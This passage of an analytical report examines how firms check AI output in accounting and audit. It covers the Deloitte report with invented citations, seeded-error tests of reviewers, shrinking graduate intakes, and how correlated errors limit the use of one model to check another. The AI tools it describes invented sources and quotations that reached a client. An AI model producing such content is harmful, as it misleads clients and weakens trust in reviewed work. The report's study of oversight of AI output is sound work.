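| Reported error rate of passed invoices | 1.0% | 0.67% |
| True error rate of passed invoices | 1.1% | 1.1% |

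The weaker reviewers leave 50% more errors in the books, yet their figures make the system look more accurate. Their figures also make the review queue look less useful, because they find something wrong with only 12% of its invoices, compared with 18% for the stronger reviewers. A manager who sees these figures might send fewer invoices for review, which would let even more errors through.

The two columns could also describe the same team a few years apart. If the reviewers' skill or attention declined, the reported error rate would fall from 1.0% to 0.67%, and the firm would probably credit the software. The example assumes that reviewers are equally good at checking the queue and the sample. They may well be worse at the sample, where only about one invoice in ninety is wrong, and the reported rate would then be even lower. Because each sample contains so few errors, chance could also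 hide the change for months.

Even a perfect reviewer of the queue could not catch the 100 errors that passed. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of American food-assistance payments, adding ordinary review of unflagged cases helps more than perfecting the review of flagged ones. If reviewers looked only at cases that the AI system had flagged and corrected 60% of the real errors among them, 17 jurisdictions would meet the simulation's target. Correcting every one would raise that number to 21, while keeping the 60% rate and adding ordinary review of unflagged cases would raise it to 24. The correction rates are assumptions, and even the lowest is well above what Biro's doctors achieved.

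### Errors that reached the client

In July 2025, an Australian government department published a 237-page report by Deloitte on the computer system behind its welfare penalties. The report cited research that didn't exist, including one non-existent book cited on five pages, and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment (Fortune, 2025). Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, alerted the media.

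Deloitte (2025) told Australia's Department of Finance in a letter that, just before delivering the report, its team had used AI tools to complete and format the citations and to shorten a summary of a court case. The team members had all received training that stressed checking AI output against the sources. They reviewed the output and corrected some errors, but missed others.

Deloitte's project team and the partner in charge should have caught the errors. The firm's chief executive accepted this in Deloitte's letter of apology (2025), writing that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The earlier letter was less critical, describing a review that had missed some errors. Both accounts could be true if somebody looked over the output but didn't compare it with the sources.

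The department that commissioned the report had agreed to Deloitte using an AI tool to analyse computer code. But Rishniw (2025), a deputy secretary there, wrote that the firm had never told the department that AI had caused the errors, and that it had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use. A careful official could still have found the invented books by searching a library catalogue, but the department was paying Deloitte to do that checking.

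Deloitte said that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive, and Deloitte refunded A$97,587. The Greens (2025), whose senators had questioned officials about the case, called the refund "measly".

Loss of skill can't explain most of these errors, since nobody needs expertise to discover that a book doesn't exist. At least one error was harder to spot: the report cited a real article on welfare law, under the wrong title, to support a point about software design. According to the journalist who contacted the department, the article argued something quite different. A reviewer would have had to read and understand the article to notice this.

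Jack Castonguay, an accounting professor quoted by CFO Dive, says firms should review AI output as if an intern or new hire had prepared it. This is sensible advice, but reviewers know from experience what interns get wrong, and AI systems also make errors that interns rarely make, such as inventing books.

EY had a similar problem in 2026. According to it-daily, GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, found many incorrect citations, contradictory claims and outdated statistics in an EY report on cybersecurity. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, but it also checked the references manually, which EY should have done before publishing the report.

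Outsiders could find the errors in both cases because the reports were public. Audit work papers are confidential, so an invented source in one could stay there unless a colleague or an inspector happened to look it up. Audit firms that Seethamraju and Hecimovic studied said they were prepared for automation bias, partly because they controlled how staff used AI tools and trained early-career auditors, but Deloitte's team had also received training.

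### Measuring reviewers with seeded errors

A firm can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some. For the invented invoice system, two experienced people would first verify a set of invoices and the data extracted from them. They would then put errors into some of the data, such as a misread total or a missing approval, and leave the rest correct. The firm would mix these invoices with ordinary work and record which ones the reviewers flagged. It would need a reliable way to remove the planted errors before they reached the accounts.

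The correct invoices are there to measure the false-alarm rate. Without it, a high hit rate means little, because a reviewer who flags everything catches every error. In the tests of AI judges described above, the two designs that asked for a yes-or-no verdict on completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but also about 32% of the perfect notes. Statisticians can combine the two rates into a single measure of how well a reviewer tells good documents from bad.

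The firm would need a fair number of seeded errors. If one team found 45 out of 50, its true hit rate would probably be between 79% and 96%. If another found 30, its rate would probably be between 46% and 72%, so the firm could be fairly confident that the first team was better. With only ten seeded errors per team, the firm could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

Planting all 50 at once would spoil the test, at least among the passed invoices. The sample of 450 normally contains about five errors, so reviewers would soon notice the increase and check more carefully. Planting five a month would take ten months, but it would raise the share of faulty invoices only from about 1% to 2%, so reviewers would be working in nearly normal conditions.

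Once the firm knows the hit rate, it can correct its other statistics. The weaker reviewers reported an error rate of 0.67%. Dividing this by their hit rate of 60% gives the true rate, 1.1%. The correction works only if the seeded errors are about as hard to find as the real ones, and if someone confirms that the reported errors are genuine.

The firm should also look at each kind of error separately, because reviewers can do well on average and still miss many errors of one kind. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used planted mistakes to test an AI checker of research papers. The checker found 60% of the 90 mistakes overall, but 67% of those in mathematics and only 54% of those in cross-references. A team of invoice reviewers might catch nearly every misread total but hardly any missing approvals.

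If reviewers checked some of the seeded invoices without seeing the AI system's output, the firm could better distinguish automation bias from a lack of skill. It could address the bias by changing how the software presents its results, and the lack of skill through training or practice. But seeded errors test only for mistakes that somebody has thought of, so the firm would have to add new kinds as reviewers, clients and auditors discovered them.

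## Are enough beginners still being hired to become reviewers?

Large firms still hire thousands of beginners a year, but fewer than in 2023. The UK's four biggest accountancy firms took on about 17% fewer in 2025 than two years earlier, and their 2026 numbers are roughly flat. AI probably explains only part of this drop. A cut of that size would reduce the supply of reviewers slowly, and firms could make up for it by keeping more of their trainees. The greater risk is in the future, because trainees' routine work has helped pay for their training, and AI systems are taking over that work.

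### How a smaller intake becomes a shortage of reviewers

Reviewers start out as beginners, so if firms hire fewer beginners today, in five to ten years they will have fewer people who can review AI output. Something similar may have happened after the 2008 financial crisis. Jess Larsen told ICAEW that many firms stopped taking apprentices then and were short of managers about five years later, although she was repeating what one person had told her.

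A hypothetical firm hires 100 beginners a year and loses 15% of its trainees each year. Those who stay can review other people's work after five years, so about 44 of each 100 become reviewers (100 × 0.85⁵). The other rows of the table change one or more of these figures.

| Situation | Beginners hired a year | Trainees who leave each year | Years to competence | New reviewers a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
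| Original firm | 100 | 15% | 5 | 44 |
| Smaller intake | 83 | 15% | 5 | 37 |
| Smaller intake, fewer leave | 83 | 12% | 5 | 44 |
| Smaller intake, slower learning | 83 | 15% | 7 | 27 |
| Smaller intake, faster learning | 83 | 15% | 3 | 51 |
| Half the intake | 50 | 15% | 5 | 22 |

If one reviewer in ten leaves each year, the original intake supports about 440 reviewers. After a 17% cut in hiring, the number stays there for five years, because everyone who will become a reviewer in that time has already joined. It falls to about 410 ten years after the cut and eventually settles at about 370. Managers would notice the problem late and couldn't solve it quickly, since any beginner they hired in response would also need five years to become a reviewer.

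The other two figures matter as much as the intake. A fall in yearly departures from 15% to 12% would cancel out the whole cut. The shortage would be much worse if AI slowed trainees' learning, and it would disappear if AI helped them learn as fast as supporters of upgrading expect. The firm might also need fewer reviewers as machine checkers improve.

A single firm can usually fill a gap by hiring from its rivals, but this stops working if those rivals have all made the same cut. Mark Freebairn, who recruits finance chiefs for the search firm Odgers, told Birchall that many companies are moving to a "diamond-shaped" finance team, with more people in the middle than at the bottom. If everyone does this, he said, "there won't be anyone to steal".

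### Hiring in 2025 and 2026

The best figures are for the UK arms of the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). Their combined intake of graduates and apprentices fell from 6,500 in 2023 to 5,400 in 2025, according to Oman Observer's *Accountancy firms cull 1,100 graduate positions* (2025). Scottish Financial News' *Big Four slash graduate jobs as AI takes over entry-level tasks* gives figures for 2024. EY and Deloitte told Oman Observer that they expected little change in 2026 (*Major accountancy firm plans 30% graduate hiring*, 2026), and ICAEW reported in April that each of the four planned to hire at least 1,000 juniors that year.

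| Firm (UK) | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 1,700 | 1,400 | 1,500 | about 1,500 planned |
| EY | 1,800 | 1,600 | 1,600 | about 1,600 planned |
| KPMG | 1,399 | 942 | about 1,000 | at least 1,000 planned |
| PwC | 1,600 | 1,500 | 1,300 | about 1,300 |

Nearly all of the fall came between 2023 and 2024. PwC was the only one of the four to cut again in 2025. PwC's UK chief executive, Marco Amitrano, now expects recruitment of young people across the sector to "push back up again" (Harris-Davison, 2026, *PwC chief*). The figures include consultants as well as accountants, so the number of trainee auditors may have changed by more or less than the total.

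Some smaller firms are hiring more beginners. Grant Thornton planned to hire 340 graduates and school leavers in the UK in 2026, 30% more than the year before. That is about 80 extra people, compared with the 1,100 places the Big Four cut. In the United States, PwC hired fewer accountants and consultants in 2026 than two years earlier, and an internal document showed that it cut its campus-hiring targets three years in a row, according to The Next Web's *PwC is hiring fewer consultants and accountants* (2026).

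Companies also employ junior accountants in their own finance departments. CPA Australia's *Businesses must strike the right balance between technology and talent* reports on a survey of 1,117 accounting and finance professionals. In it, 19% of businesses across the Asia-Pacific region said they had reduced or stopped junior accounting hiring because of AI. The share was 32% in mainland China and 8% in Australia. Unlike most hiring statistics, the survey included a direct question about AI, but it doesn't show how many jobs disappeared, because a company that left one post empty counts the same as one that stopped hiring juniors altogether.

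Junior accountants in Singapore seem to be doing better. The country's accountancy institute sees no clear sign of cuts to junior hiring, according to The Star's *AI poised to reshape accounting*. Recent figures showed that all accountancy graduates of the National University of Singapore had jobs, as did 96% of those from Nanyang Technological University. But these are two of the country's best universities, so their graduates may be the last to have trouble finding work.

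In a survey that Birchall cites, nearly two-thirds of finance chiefs said juniors would make up a smaller share of their teams within three years. None of these figures covers the analysts who check customers' identities or investigate suspicious payments, so the future supply of compliance reviewers is much harder to judge.

### Other reasons for the cuts

Several things besides AI would have reduced the Big Four's hiring. TechMarketView's *Big Four's AI-driven graduate cuts risk long-term industry damage* (2025) attributes the cuts to AI in its headline but also mentions a slump in consulting after the pandemic and shrinking client budgets. Amitrano rejects the AI explanation completely and blames economic instability and low investment. His firm, PwC, has an interest in that explanation, but the timing supports it, because most of the cuts had happened by 2024, when AI systems were far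 worse at audit work than they are now.

The firms had also hired unusually many people just before the cuts, so a fall measured from 2023 starts near a peak. High Fliers Research's *The Graduate Market in 2024* (2024) found that leading British employers recruited heavily in 2021 and 2022 to make up for the pandemic, then took on 6.4% fewer graduates in 2023. EY (2022) called its 2022 intake a record and said it had hired more than 3,600 students over three years, or about 1,200 a year. Its current 1,600 is well above that, if it still counts recruits the same way.

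When fewer people resign, firms need fewer replacements. KPMG gave low attrition as one reason for cutting 2,700 American jobs in 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Four Reshape Consulting Workforce, Strategy With Rare Layoffs*. *How AI is forcing the Big Four to rethink graduate training* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) reports that British trainees are also staying longer after they qualify. In the invented firm, a fall in departures made up for the smaller intake, so real cuts in intake may cause a smaller shortage than their size suggests.

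Offshoring, by contrast, moves the training to another country. People Matters reports that between 2023 and 2024 KPMG's staff shrank by 7% in the UK and grew by 10% in Pakistan, while Deloitte's shrank by 5% in the Netherlands and grew by 9% in Malaysia. These percentages cover all staff, not just juniors, and the offices may differ greatly in size. If the work done abroad includes vouching, some future reviewers may be learning there. A British firm could still run short of people who know British clients and tax rules.

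### Young workers in American payroll data

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on AI and entry-level jobs in general. It uses ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month, and divides occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

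The gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) found the same pattern in exposed occupations. Employment has fallen mainly where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and is flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work.

Two Google economists, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), dispute that AI is the cause. In *Looking for the Ladder*, they show that job advertisements in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT came out. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates that March. In late 2023, few large businesses were even planning to use AI, and advertisements for junior and senior jobs fell roughly in parallel.

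They also explain how a general hiring freeze can look like a problem specific to young workers. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and nobody hires for a year, the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the 22–25 group shrinks by a quarter. Every older group gains as many people as it loses, so it stays the same size.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues give good evidence that interest rates don't explain the fall in young people's employment. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, it fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, and by 17.8 points after they allowed for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. The gap also kept growing long after rates had peaked. However, their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may not fit office work well.

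Other doubts are harder to dismiss, including several that Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise themselves. The fall halves to about 9 points when they allow for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation. That could mean something else has hurt graduates, or that AI is best at what people learn at university. Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic, and about 13 of the 30 points they have lost since mid-2020 only reversed that boom. In a large government survey, the gap between 2022 and 2024 was about 2 points and could be zero, compared with 13 in the payroll data.

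AI has therefore probably reduced entry-level hiring somewhat, though how much is uncertain. The study covers every kind of job and gives no separate figure for auditors. Trainees who weren't hired in 2023 will be missing from the supply of reviewers in 2028, whatever the cause. But hiring should recover if the economy caused the drop, and may not if AI did.

### Who pays for training

An auditor's skills are useful to many employers, so a firm that pays to teach them may lose the trainee to a rival that paid nothing. Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics explains in *The AI Becker problem* (Silicon Continent) that firms dealt with this problem, which the economist Gary Becker identified, by giving juniors work that earned the firm money while they learned. For example, a law firm can charge clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts.

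Suppose a trainee auditor costs her firm £60,000 a year, including the time seniors spend on her work papers, and does vouching worth £65,000 to clients. The firm makes a profit even if she leaves on the day she qualifies. If software can do the same vouching for £5,000, clients won't pay much more than that for hers. The firm then loses about £55,000 a year by employing her, and she may leave once she qualifies.

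Cooke (2026), in *The silent cost of AI efficiency*, describes a Melbourne firm that seems to have made this calculation. It spent $180,000 on AI for its compliance and tax work, which cut turnaround times by 30%. Six months later, the partner in charge didn't renew two graduate positions because "the numbers didn't support them".

The Big Four have another reason to train people who will leave. Ward-Brennan reports that they regard former trainees as valuable contacts, some of whom will rise to senior jobs at client companies. These contacts give the firms some return on training even when trainees' routine work no longer covers the cost. A small practice has fewer former trainees to bring it business.

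### Two models of apprenticeship

Garicano and Luis Rayo of Northwestern University analyse this bargain mathematically in *Training in the Age of AI*. They assume that trainees work in exchange for training because they can't afford to pay for it and can't credibly promise to pay later. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) explains that AI then has two opposing effects. It raises the level of skill trainees need before they are worth anything to the firm, because they must be able to do something that AI can't. It may also make full training more valuable, because fully trained people can produce more with AI.

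The result depends on the ratio of a fully trained person's output to that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If this ratio is above e (about 2.72), training people is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below e, this is no longer guaranteed and training gets shorter. Further advances in AI could then end training altogether.

A simplified version shows where e comes from. Suppose a trained auditor produces one unit of work a year, trainees work without pay, and everyone discounts the future at a continuous rate of 20% a year. Trainees can leave at any time and earn a living from what they have learned so far, so the firm must teach just fast enough to make staying worthwhile. A trainee's output therefore has to grow at 20% a year until it reaches one unit. Longer training gives the firm more years of free work, but the trainee starts from a lower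 level and produces less in any given year. The firm does best with five years of training (1 ÷ 0.2), and the trainee then starts at 1/e, or about 37%, of a trained auditor's output.

If AI can do all work below 30% of a trained auditor's level for free, nothing changes, because trainees already start above that. If it can do everything below 60%, trainees must start at 60%, training lasts only about two and a half years, and the firm earns 17% less from it. At 90%, training lasts about six months and the firm earns 74% less. But if AI also doubles what a trained auditor can produce, 60% of the old level is only 30% of the new one, and training is as attractive as before.

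This version assumes the firm can bring a trainee up to the starting level at once. In auditing that could take years, during which the trainee would earn the firm nothing, so these figures may understate the threat. Rayo hopes universities will get graduates past that level before they start work. Firms could also require trainees to accept lower pay long after qualifying, or governments could subsidise training, but someone would have to bear a large cost.

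Enrique Ide's model in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* shows that less knowledge can be passed on even if the number of trainees doesn't fall. Novices in the model become as skilled as the expert they work for. They would like to pay the best experts for a place, but they have no savings and wages can't go below zero, so those experts have more applicants than places. When machines take over routine tasks, each of the best experts needs fewer novices. The novices they no longer hire work for weaker experts, learn less, and later pass on less. Output rises immediately but then grows more slowly.

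The opposite happens if automation saves the best experts enough time to take on many more projects, because they may then need more novices overall. Ide thinks the early evidence on AI fits the first outcome better, but evidence on where displaced trainees go is still anecdotal. Some graduates may be joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. Grant Thornton's larger intake is consistent with this, but the shift would harm the profession only if trainees learn less there than they would have at KPMG. A mid-sized firm that gives juniors more varied work might teach them just as well.

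### Hiring fewer people and training them better

James Tucker of Boston Consulting Group thinks companies can manage with fewer juniors. In *AI is rewriting the entry-level finance job* (Estrada, 2026), he recommends hiring for judgement and giving the remaining manual work to a small group, so that each person still gets enough practice. That work includes the roughly 10% of reconciliations that are hard to automate. He also thinks juniors should be present when managers make real decisions.

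If only 10% of the manual work is left and a firm halves its intake, each trainee gets a fifth of the practice that earlier trainees had. To give each one as much as before, the firm would have to cut its intake by 90%. The invented firm would then produce about four reviewers a year instead of 44. Tucker's plan could still work if trainees learn much more from hard reconciliations than from easy ones. With half the intake, they would have to learn about five times as much from each hard reconciliation as earlier trainees learned from an average one, and nobody has measured whether they do.

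A small intake also makes each departure matter more. If the invented firm halved its hiring and still wanted 44 new reviewers a year, it would have to keep its annual trainee losses below 3%, and rivals want to hire well-trained people with a rare skill. Firms would also have fewer chances to find out who is good at the work. In the old system that Tucker describes, they hired large groups and watched who rose to the top. PwC UK can be selective because it had 60,000 applications for 2,000 entry-level places (The Irish Times, *PwC UK applications jump 35% in graduate jobs drought*, 2026), but an interview may not reveal who will notice a missing approval three years later.

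In a global BCG survey that Estrada cites, half of senior leaders said they were seeing deskilling in their organisations, and more than half named slower development of junior staff as a cause. The survey recorded leaders' impressions rather than measuring skills, and BCG sells advice on such problems. PwC UK has decided not to automate some junior work so that its staff can develop judgement. This would let more trainees practise than Tucker's plan would, but PwC gives up some of the savings from AI. A competitor that automates everything can also still try to hire the people PwC has trained.

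## How much checking skill is worth keeping as machine checkers improve?

An organisation needs enough checking skill to manage from when a machine checker fails until other help arrives. That may be very little if the documents can wait or another checker can take over. A better machine makes the skill less valuable on ordinary days, but the case for letting it go is weaker for days when the machine fails. A second AI system can cover a simple outage, but it offers much less protection against errors the first one misses, because AI systems tend to miss the same ones.

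### One scale for people and machines

Gan and Gan model how much skill an organisation would choose to keep. They measure it with the sensitivity index, which comes from signal detection theory, the statistics of telling a signal from noise:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.645. A team that catches half of the faulty invoices and wrongly flags 5% of the correct ones therefore has a d' of 1.645. A team that flags invoices at random has a d' of zero, however many it flags.

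The index measures skill separately from strictness. If the same team became stricter and wrongly flagged 20% of the correct invoices, it would catch 79% of the faulty ones, but its d' would still be 1.645.

Machine checkers can be given the same test, and some do badly. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) tested whether language models could find numerical inconsistencies in company accounts. In nine of 14 runs, the model wrongly flagged 95% to 100% of the correct accounts. Another run raised no false alarms. It caught every error in accounts with exact figures and 79% in accounts with rounded figures, which real accounts use.

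When two sources of evidence are independent, their squared d' values add up to the square of their combined d'. Each source gives an imperfect indication of whether the document is wrong, and combining them gives a more accurate one. Suppose the team with a d' of 1.645 works with a machine checker whose d' is 2.5. The squares, 2.71 and 6.25, add up to 8.96, so the combined d' is 2.99. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the team alone would catch 50% of errors, the checker alone 80%, and the two together 91%.

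### Why a better checker lowers the return on skill

Extra evidence helps less as the existing evidence improves. In Gan and Gan's example, people with no specialist training have a squared index of 0.25. The table shows how much they would gain from one unit of trained skill (enough to raise the squared index by one) at a constant false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Machine checker (squared index) | Errors caught without trained skill | Errors caught with one unit of skill | Gain in percentage points |
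|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 29.9% | 17 |
| Weakest (2.25) | 47.5% | 58.9% | 11 |
| Middle (6.25) | 81.7% | 86.3% | 5 |
| Best (16) | 99.15% | 99.39% | 0.2 |

An organisation maintains its staff's checking skill through training and hours of manual practice. When its machine checker improves, the last hour of practice prevents fewer errors on ordinary days and is no longer worth the time. The organisation drops that hour, and skill settles at a lower level. Skill is still just as valuable when the checker is down, but that happens too rarely to justify the extra practice.

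The managers in the model foresee the loss of skill and accept it, unlike those at the Finnish accounting firm, who didn't notice it.

### What happens when the checker fails

Gan and Gan simulated three organisations that differ only in their machine checker. Each organisation loses 15% of its checking skill per period, which could be a month or a year, unless it replaces what it loses. The checker is out of action a fifth of the time, and outages average about eight periods. The results below depend on chosen inputs and are not measured failure rates.

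| Machine checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

After working with the best checker for a long time, the staff are not much better at checking than untrained people, who would catch 12.6%. They recover because the organisation starts rebuilding their skill immediately.

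The best checker still gives the lowest expected cost. Over a long history that includes the failures, an organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for one with the weakest. If both start with the same skill, the combined cost of upkeep and errors is about 60% lower with the best checker. A firm that refused the best checker to protect its reviewers' skill would therefore miss more errors, as supporters of letting the skill go would expect.

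However, the organisation with the best checker makes most of its mistakes when the checker fails. During those failures it misses 41.3% of errors, compared with 23.0% for the organisation with the weakest checker. A bank might not accept a period in which it misses four out of ten suspicious customers, even if its average is excellent. It could set a minimum standard, such as catching at least half of all errors whenever the checker is down. In the simulation, this standard adds no cost with the two weaker checkers, because those organisations already keep enough skill to meet it. With the best checker it adds about 15% to the cost, but the total is still a third lower than with the middle checker. On these figures, a firm should buy the better checker and spend part of the savings on practice.

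A firm may not keep enough checking skill on its own if other people bear most of the harm from missed errors. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm keeps so little skill that it catches 23% of errors when the checker first fails, while one that bears all of the harm catches 50%. Audit firms are probably in this position to some extent, since investors also lose money when an auditor misses an error. A firm's decision to let a skill go is therefore poor evidence that the public no longer needs it.

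To decide how much skill to keep, a firm also needs to know how long a vendor's outages last, not just its average uptime. Two services may both be down 20% of the time, one in many short outages and the other in a few long ones. When outages are long, a firm has more reason to start rebuilding skill as soon as one begins, because it will probably continue. In Gan and Gan's example, when outages are long, the first unit of skill is worth more than twice as much during an outage as while the checker is working.

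### Two calculations for a review team

Suppose a firm wants its reviewers to catch 90% of faulty invoices without the machine checker, while wrongly flagging 5% of the correct ones. They need a d' of z(90%) − z(5%) = 2.926. Its square is 8.56, and subtracting the 0.25 that untrained people already have leaves 8.31 units of trained skill. The organisation with the middle checker keeps 2.46 units, so it would need about 3.4 times as much to meet this standard.

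If the firm processes 10,000 invoices and 300 are faulty, its reviewers would have to catch 270 of those and wrongly flag no more than 485 of the other 9,700. That may be difficult. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026), people checking financial documents found 61% of the planted errors that took only general knowledge to spot, about 45% of those that took financial knowledge, and 44% of those that took reasoning across the document. Those documents were much longer than an invoice, so invoice reviewers should do better, but contract reviewers might not.

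The second calculation accounts for the delay before new training takes effect. Suppose the team loses 10% of its skill every quarter, and new training takes four quarters to have any effect. The team must then manage alone at the start of the failure and for the next three quarters. If it starts with exactly the skill it needs, it will have 90% of that after one quarter, 81% after two and 73% after three. To still have enough after three quarters, it must start with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or 1.372, times the requirement.

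For the invoice team, this means starting with 11.4 units of skill instead of 8.31. It would then catch 96% of errors on the first day and 90% three quarters later. If it started at 90%, it would catch only 81% by then. The same arithmetic applies to resignations. A firm that loses a tenth of its competent reviewers each quarter must start with 28 to still have 20 after three quarters.

These loss rates and delays are invented, and a real team might need a smaller reserve. Reviewers who check documents by hand during a failure are also practising, which should slow or reverse the loss of skill. Trainees already partway through their courses may qualify in time to help. But the Finnish accountants took about two years to recover, and their later progress did not help clients whose accounts were wrong in the first months.

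### When reviewers can leave

An organisation can lose the skill it builds, because reviewers can take it to another employer. In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) model firms whose AI system does the work better than their staff. In the model, giving a person a real part in the work lowers output today but builds or preserves skill for later. They distinguish improvements in capability, which make the system's work better when it runs, from improvements in reliability, which make it fail less often.

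In Singh and colleagues' model, a firm whose staff can't leave involves them in the work only so that they can take over when the system fails. It gives the most work to the least skilled, who improve the most and are the easiest to bring up to a useful level. The firm involves staff less as the system becomes more reliable, but not as it becomes more capable. In Gan and Gan's model, by contrast, a better machine checker reduces skill. The models differ because Singh and colleagues assume that staff don't improve the output while the machine is working. Which model fits document review better depends on whether reviewers catch errors that the software misses while it is working normally.

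The pattern can reverse when staff are free to move and all firms pay the same market wage. Firms then compete for people by offering jobs that build skill. They give the most hands-on work to people just below the AI system's level, who slow production least and gain the most in future pay. In this case, a more capable system increases hands-on work because staff can learn more from it. A more reliable system can increase or reduce hands-on work, because staff in this model learn most from a system that works only some of the time.

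A bank that mainly fears a failure of its machine checker would therefore give manual cases to its weakest anti-money-laundering analysts, and could end up with a broad reserve of adequate reviewers. A bank that mainly fears resignations might instead give those cases to some of its best analysts, which could leave it with a few very good reviewers.

Staff mobility can also discourage training, as Becker's argument about apprentices suggests. If staff care little about how much skill a job builds, firms involve them less than they would if nobody could leave. In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, two identical firms end up making different choices, and the one that doesn't build skill earns about 4% more because it can later hire people the other has trained.

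The model is of little use for understanding experienced auditors, because it assumes that anyone at or above the AI system's level keeps their skill without practice. In the model, an audit manager who stops reading leases would lose no skill until the software became better than her. The model is more useful for thinking about juniors, but nobody has yet tested its predictions on firms.

### A second machine instead of people

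If the first checker stops working, a backup from another vendor may be better than a human reserve. In Gan and Gan's example, staff who have relied on the best checker catch 21.5% of errors when it fails. By the rule for adding squared indices, they would catch about 53% with a backup as good as the weakest checker, and about 84% with one as good as the middle checker. A firm could switch to such a backup in a day, while training people to that standard could take years.

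But the two systems need to depend on different things. A backup is no use if it runs on the cloud service that has failed, or if a new tax rule makes both systems wrong.

Many firms would like a second machine to catch the first one's errors in routine work. *MADP* (2026) describes a document system in which several models can read the same page. The system gives a higher confidence score to values on which the models agree and sends disagreements to a person. This works only if the models make different mistakes.

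Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers miss the same error. If each misses a share p of the errors, and r is the correlation between their misses, both miss:

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If two checkers each miss 10% of the errors and their misses are uncorrelated, both would miss 1%, or three of the 300 faulty invoices. With a correlation of 0.36, both would miss 4.2%, or about 13 invoices. That correlation is the average that Gorbett and colleagues found for pairs of models from the same family when they judged true-or-false statements, using one method of reading the models' internal activity. Pairs from different families had a correlation of 0.26, which would reduce the shared misses only to about ten invoices. In the tests, using different families cut the share of false statements that both models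 accepted from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, the share rose slightly. The accuracy of the two checkers matters more than whether they come from different families.

Adding more models doesn't help much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine were worth about two independent votes, and a majority vote was no better than the best single model. Kohli puts human annotators at four to six effective votes, which suggests that people's errors overlap less. But the correct answer in these tests was defined by a majority vote among people, which may bias the comparison in their favor.

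The results for law are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84%, lower than the best model alone, which scored 90.5%.

Better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to make more similar errors. If this pattern holds, each generation would make fewer mistakes, but a second model would catch a smaller share of them.

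### Errors that come from shared instructions

Models can also miss the same thing because their users set them up in the same way. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, had four models search 15,600 American annual reports for numerical limits in loan agreements, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. All four read the same selected passages under the same instructions. Two stronger models then read a sample of the reports in full. About 5% of the reports in which all four models had found no limit did contain one. Of the reports that contained a limit, all four had missed it in about one in eight.

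Gun traced all 16 missed limits in the main sample to the shared set-up. Five were outside the passages that the software had selected. Eight were of a kind that Gun wanted to count but the instructions hadn't asked for. Two were formulas, which the software didn't accept as numbers. All four models found the last limit, but the sentence containing it ran across a page break, and they left out the page number and header when they quoted it. An automatic check therefore couldn't find the quotation and deleted all four answers.

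Some of these are differences of definition more than failures to read. If Gun counts only ordinary limits that a borrower must meet at all times, the share of wrong "no" answers falls from 5% to about 1%. Even so, a firm that sent only disagreements to a person would never discover these cases. A second checker would be more useful if it chose its own passages and had separately written instructions. People also need to read some complete documents on which the machines agree, because they could miss the same clauses if they worked from the same extracts and checklist.

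Using different models still has some benefit. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in computer code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model plus one by a different model found 56.7%. The different model may simply have been a better reviewer, since two reviews by the different model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. Song also couldn't fully verify the records of the same-model reviews.

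Machines can sometimes make up for a reviewer's lack of skill. Margondai and colleagues cite a study in which debates between capable models raised weaker judges' accuracy from 60% to 88% when the debaters had information that the judges lacked. The gains shrank or disappeared in other settings. Debate also needs working models, so it wouldn't help in a general outage.

### Waiting or flagging more

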